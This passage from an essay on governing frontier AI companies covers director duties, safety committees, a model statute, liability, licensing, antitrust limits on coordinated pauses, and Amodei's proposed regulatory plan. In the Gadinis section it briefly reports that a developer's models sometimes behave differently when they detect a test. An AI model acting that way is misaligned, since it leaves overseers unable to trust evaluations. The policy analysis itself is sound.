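Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018, would have changed directors' duties most broadly. It would have required every American company with annual receipts above $1 billion to obtain a federal charter. Directors of these companies would have had to seek a "general public benefit," meaning a material positive impact on society from the business as a whole, and to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects. In effect, the bill would have made the PBC form compulsory for large companies. The government could have revoked the charter of a company that broke the law repeatedly and egregiously. Congress never voted on the bill.

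Under the bill, employees would have elected at least 40% of the directors. At a manufacturer, that might have made the board more careful about dangerous work. But employees at AI companies often own valuable shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies them as a source of pressure for profit. The bill did address this incentive for executives, who would have had to wait five years before selling shares they received as pay.

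Fan and Nguyen propose a smaller change. They want states to amend their company law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, much as listed companies have audit committees. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it.

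The safety committee would resemble OpenAI's but lack the express power to halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could publish a list of candidates. Members chosen from that list may not be very independent of investors.

In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) use "duty of AI due care" to mean what they think directors' existing duty of care now requires. The AI Act regulates companies that supply or use AI and does not directly address their boards. But it requires documentation, human oversight and advance assessment of risks, and they expect courts to judge directors against those practices. Directors would need to understand the technology well enough to question it, look for risks before they materialize and build respect for the rule of law into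 their oversight.

Montagnani and Passador write mainly about companies that rely on AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Their reasoning would also support requiring an AI developer's directors to understand a safety report. They also warn that paperwork can replace judgment, in which case the business judgment rule would protect directors who had stopped using their judgment.

Legislators could instead tighten the PBC rules by requiring AI developers to become PBCs, demanding outside audits of their public benefit reports, letting smaller stockholders sue and removing the protection from damages. In the abstract of a paper on LexBlog, Goldblatt criticizes that protection because it covers the decisions that most need policing. Yet Goldblatt expects even stricter PBC rules to miss the most important risks, including commercial pressure that builds up without triggering a formal decision.

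Gadinis focuses on whether outsiders would learn of a failure at the company. He notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem long before outsiders did. He thinks monitoring is Anthropic's weakest point. The company has warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. Gadinis therefore looks to an independent evaluator, which Anthropic is already working to develop. A statute could require every developer to give such an evaluator access.

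| Proposal | New goal for directors? | Could the board in the worked example still release on Monday? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountable Capitalism Act | Yes, a balance of interests | Yes, if it weighed the harm to outsiders |
| Mandatory safety committee | No | Yes, after hearing the committee |
| AI due care | No | Yes, if it understood the report |
| Stricter PBC rules | Yes, a balance of interests | Yes, but more people could challenge it |
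| Independent evaluator | No | Yes, but outsiders could find out |

### An illustrative clause

A statute would have to be more specific to forbid the release. The clause below is the author's illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

> (1) This duty applies to every director of a company that trains frontier AI models and offers them in the United States, wherever it is incorporated. (2) The duty arises when the company's safety staff or a licensed evaluator reports in writing that training, using or releasing a model creates a risk of catastrophe above the regulator's limit. (3) The directors must prevent the company from starting or continuing that activity until a licensed evaluator confirms that the risk is below the limit. (4) In carrying out this duty, directors may not weigh revenue, the share price, the company's competitive position or their own financial interests. (5)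 The regulator, a state attorney general or any stockholder may sue to enforce this duty. (6) A court may order the company to halt the activity or withdraw the model. It may remove directors who knowingly breached the duty and make them repay any personal gain. It may not award damages for an honest mistake.

In the worked example, an early release carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, and society as a whole is better off waiting at any risk above 0.05%. If the regulator set its limit at 0.05%, the directors would have to wait once the safety staff reported the risk. Unlike OpenAI's mission-only clause, which controls what directors may consider, this rule would also determine their decision.

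### Would judges have to assess the technology?

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether an AI model is dangerous. They rarely have technical training, and they already defer to boards on ordinary business decisions. A duty to "avoid unreasonable risk" would require them to judge a model's safety with little guidance.

Under the illustrative clause, a judge would have simpler questions to decide, such as whether the directors received a report that the limit had been exceeded and whether the company went ahead without an evaluator's confirmation. Courts routinely decide questions like these. Defenders of a broader duty could point out that judges already hear cases about drugs and aircraft, with help from expert witnesses.

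But this only moves the technical problem to the evaluator. Nobody can yet confidently distinguish a 0.05% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block models are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A statute would probably need a cruder trigger, such as a model's ability to give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen.

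A company that could choose its own evaluator would look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The regulator should therefore assign the evaluators. The clause also gives managers a reason to discourage safety staff from putting bad news in writing, so it would work only alongside protections for staff who report risks.

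### Answering to everyone, or to no one

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made the best-known case against broad duties in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argue that directors who must serve many groups are harder to hold to account, because they can defend almost any decision as good for at least one group. Directors' incentives would also stay the same, since stockholders would still elect them and much of their pay would still depend on the share price.

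Bebchuk and Tallarita backed this up with evidence from companies. In 2019 the chief executives of more than 180 large American companies signed a Business Roundtable statement promising to serve all their stakeholders. When Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign, 48 answered, and only one said its board had. A chief executive who expected the promise to change how the company was run would normally have consulted the board first.

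In a later study with Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. The directors negotiated high prices for stockholders, and often benefits for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else.

William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali defended stakeholder governance in a 2021 reply. Its supporters point out that directors already make trade-offs between groups whenever they set wages or close a plant. They add that a single goal doesn't make directors accountable in practice if courts almost never review how they pursue it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about complexity, but it doesn't explain why directors would start protecting people who can't vote them out.

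The objection defeats most of the case for Warren's balancing duty, but it is weaker against the illustrative clause because directors would have one task, on one kind of risk, and an outsider could tell whether they had done it. Their incentives would still be a problem. A board that wanted to release the model would seek an evaluator's confirmation as quickly as possible, and might not give the safety staff enough time to find anything wrong.

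Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that promises of responsible management make legislators less willing to regulate. A safety duty could have the same effect if politicians passed it because it was cheaper than setting up a competent regulator.

### Loyalty to stockholders and to outsiders

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies that collect people's personal data should owe them duties like those doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients. Under his proposal, Facebook would have to be loyal to its users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that Facebook's directors already owed loyalty to its stockholders. The company made money by holding users' attention and selling advertising, so its directors would often have to betray one group to serve the other. Khan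 and Pozen thought lawmakers should consider changing the business model itself, for example through competition law.

An AI board would face the same conflict if one law required it to protect humanity and another required it to maximize stockholders' wealth. Balkin replied in 2020 that there was no real conflict, because directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required the company to protect its users, obeying the statute would not be disloyal to stockholders.

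Balkin's reply is convincing and suggests a simpler way to draft the clause. The statute could forbid the *company* to release a model above the risk limit, without mentioning directors. A director of a Delaware company who knowingly approved such a release would then breach her existing duty of loyalty. Nobody would need to examine whether she had weighed revenue, because no reason would excuse the release.

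### Moving away, and who may sue

Fan and Nguyen would put their committee in state company law, so a startup could avoid it by reincorporating in another state. A state can't easily prevent this by applying its rules to companies incorporated elsewhere. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California rule on stockholder voting to a Delaware company, even though the rule was written for companies that did most of their business in California.

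Warren's answer was a federal charter. The illustrative clause would instead apply to any developer that offers its models in the United States, much as product safety laws apply to products sold there. It would need to be federal law to override state company law. Few developers would give up the American market to avoid it. A foreign company that published its model's weights online would be much harder to reach, because it might have no American office, assets or directors.

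The clause lets any stockholder sue, however few shares she owns, because large investors usually profit from an early release. The plaintiff could win only a court order or the return of a director's gains, so lawyers would have little prospect of a large settlement. This limit would reduce the risk, which companies would raise as an objection, that someone could buy one share to harass them.

Congress could go further and let anyone sue. The Clean Air Act has let citizens sue polluters since 1970, generally after 60 days' notice. In the worked example, the company would release the model long before the 60 days were up. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and a tiny share of a worldwide risk might not qualify. Public officials would therefore do most of the enforcing.

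Harsher remedies could drive away good directors. After *Van Gorkom*, companies complained that insurance had become expensive and directors hard to recruit. The clause therefore punishes only knowing breaches. A careless director who never asked for the safety report would not be punished under the clause, although she might still violate her oversight duty.

### Making companies pay for the risk

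A legislature could make dangerous decisions more expensive for the company instead of telling directors what to decide. Ordinary liability can't do this for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way around that limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse, so that a company would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

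Suppose the early release in the worked example also carries a 2% chance of a warning accident that does $100 million of damage. Because the company is worth only $900 billion, it would not pay for $9.1 billion of the expected harm from a disaster. A court could make it bear that amount by awarding $455 billion in punitive damages after a warning accident, since 2% of $455 billion is $9.1 billion. The company could survive the award, and its board would have a strong financial reason to wait.

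Such an award would be 4,550 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional, so this one would almost certainly fail on appeal. The method also does nothing about a disaster that is not preceded by a smaller accident.

Compulsory insurance would charge the company before anything went wrong. American nuclear operators have had a special insurance system since 1957, and all of them must now contribute if one reactor has a serious accident. This gives each operator a reason to watch the others. But the system provides only about $16 billion, or 0.16% of the harm in the worked example, and the law limits the operators' liability in return.

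Amodei opposes weakening existing liability and says obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care. A victim would therefore have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how a model works. Both think liability is necessary but not enough.

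### Licensing and the power to block a model

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had approved it. Drug companies already work under such a system. The directors in the worked example would have no decision to make on Monday, however much they cared about the $2 billion.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred developers from deploying advanced models without taking part in a federal testing program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. Even that might not deter the company in the worked example, which would owe about $90 million over three months and gain $2 billion. A regulator needs the power to stop a release as well as to fine the company. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models.

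Regulators make mistakes too. Officials get the blame for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they delayed, so they may hold back models that the public would be better off having. They may also depend on the companies they supervise, as when the Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

A license to sell a model would also not cover dangers that arise before the sale, such as theft of its weights. To keep the model contained at every stage, the regulator would need authority over training and internal use.

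### Amodei's legislative plan

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law that would grant much of this authority. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees and check whether its safety controls worked as described.

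Under Amodei's plan, the government could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a clear administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas. None of the plan's five principles changes directors' duties.

The plan would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. A 90-day wait would match the three-month delay in the worked example, but the company could still sell the model on Monday. The rule targets the risk that AI systems will build ever stronger successors with little human involvement.

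Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also agrees that the government should be able to block models, since he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public. But he thinks the plan is too weak. His group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. He also wants an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

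Other critics distrust Amodei himself. When he first proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The November plan would address Karpf's point about penalties if Congress backed it with real enforcement, but the conflict of interest would remain, because a large company can afford compliance costs that might keep out a smaller competitor.

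Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they may still meet resistance from the White House, as Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

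### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The leading developers could try to solve the race problem themselves by agreeing not to release a certain kind of model for three months. In the race example, an 80% chance of a rival release cut the public benefit of waiting from $5 billion to $1 billion. If the developers all kept to the agreement, the benefit would return to $5 billion.

An agreement among competitors to delay a product might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay limits what customers can buy. Companies that break the law can face criminal fines, and their customers can sue for three times their losses.

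A safety motive may not excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that they were restricting a danger rather than a price, but the legal risk would be large.

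Directors could not excuse an illegal agreement by citing humanity's interests, and OpenAI's mission-only clause offers no exemption from federal law.

Without an agreement to delay, a company can still stop on its own and explain why, and companies can share safety research and jointly lobby Congress for a rule that would bind them all. A public offer to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as illegal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

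Congress could exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act already provides a defense for some agreements that the government has approved and supervises. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." Rivals who are allowed to discuss how fast to develop a technology can use the same meetings to protect their profits. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it.

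A public rule avoids most of this difficulty. If a regulator orders every developer to wait, the companies are obeying the law and don't need to negotiate with one another. An exemption makes sense mainly as a temporary measure, with officials present at the negotiations and the terms made public.

### Would a board duty still matter?

If Congress gave a regulator the power to block dangerous models, a separate duty on directors would add little where the regulator had authority. Delaware law already forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law, so they would be responsible for obeying the regulator's orders. Legislators with limited time should therefore create the regulator first.

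Rules will always leave gaps, however, and Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A general duty could apply to a new danger before legislators had heard of it. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon make a similar argument about banks in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). They argue that managers paid to raise the share price look for ways around the rules, so directors of the most important financial firms should be liable for careless decisions that endanger the whole financial system.

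Britain imposes some personal responsibility in banking. Since 2016, each senior manager has had a defined area of responsibility, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in that area. The manager owes this duty to the regulator, so enforcement doesn't depend on stockholders who may have profited from the violation.

An AI statute could take the same approach to information, which is what regulators most need from a board. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about the 737 MAX's flight control software. A regulator that doesn't know about a fault can't act on it, even if it has the power to ground planes or block AI models.

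Suppose the regulator approves the model in the worked example on Friday, and the safety staff find a new fault on Sunday. The company has its license, so releasing the model on Monday may be legal. If directors had a duty to report the fault before the release, and faced a ban from the industry for knowingly staying silent, the regulator would have a chance to stop the release.
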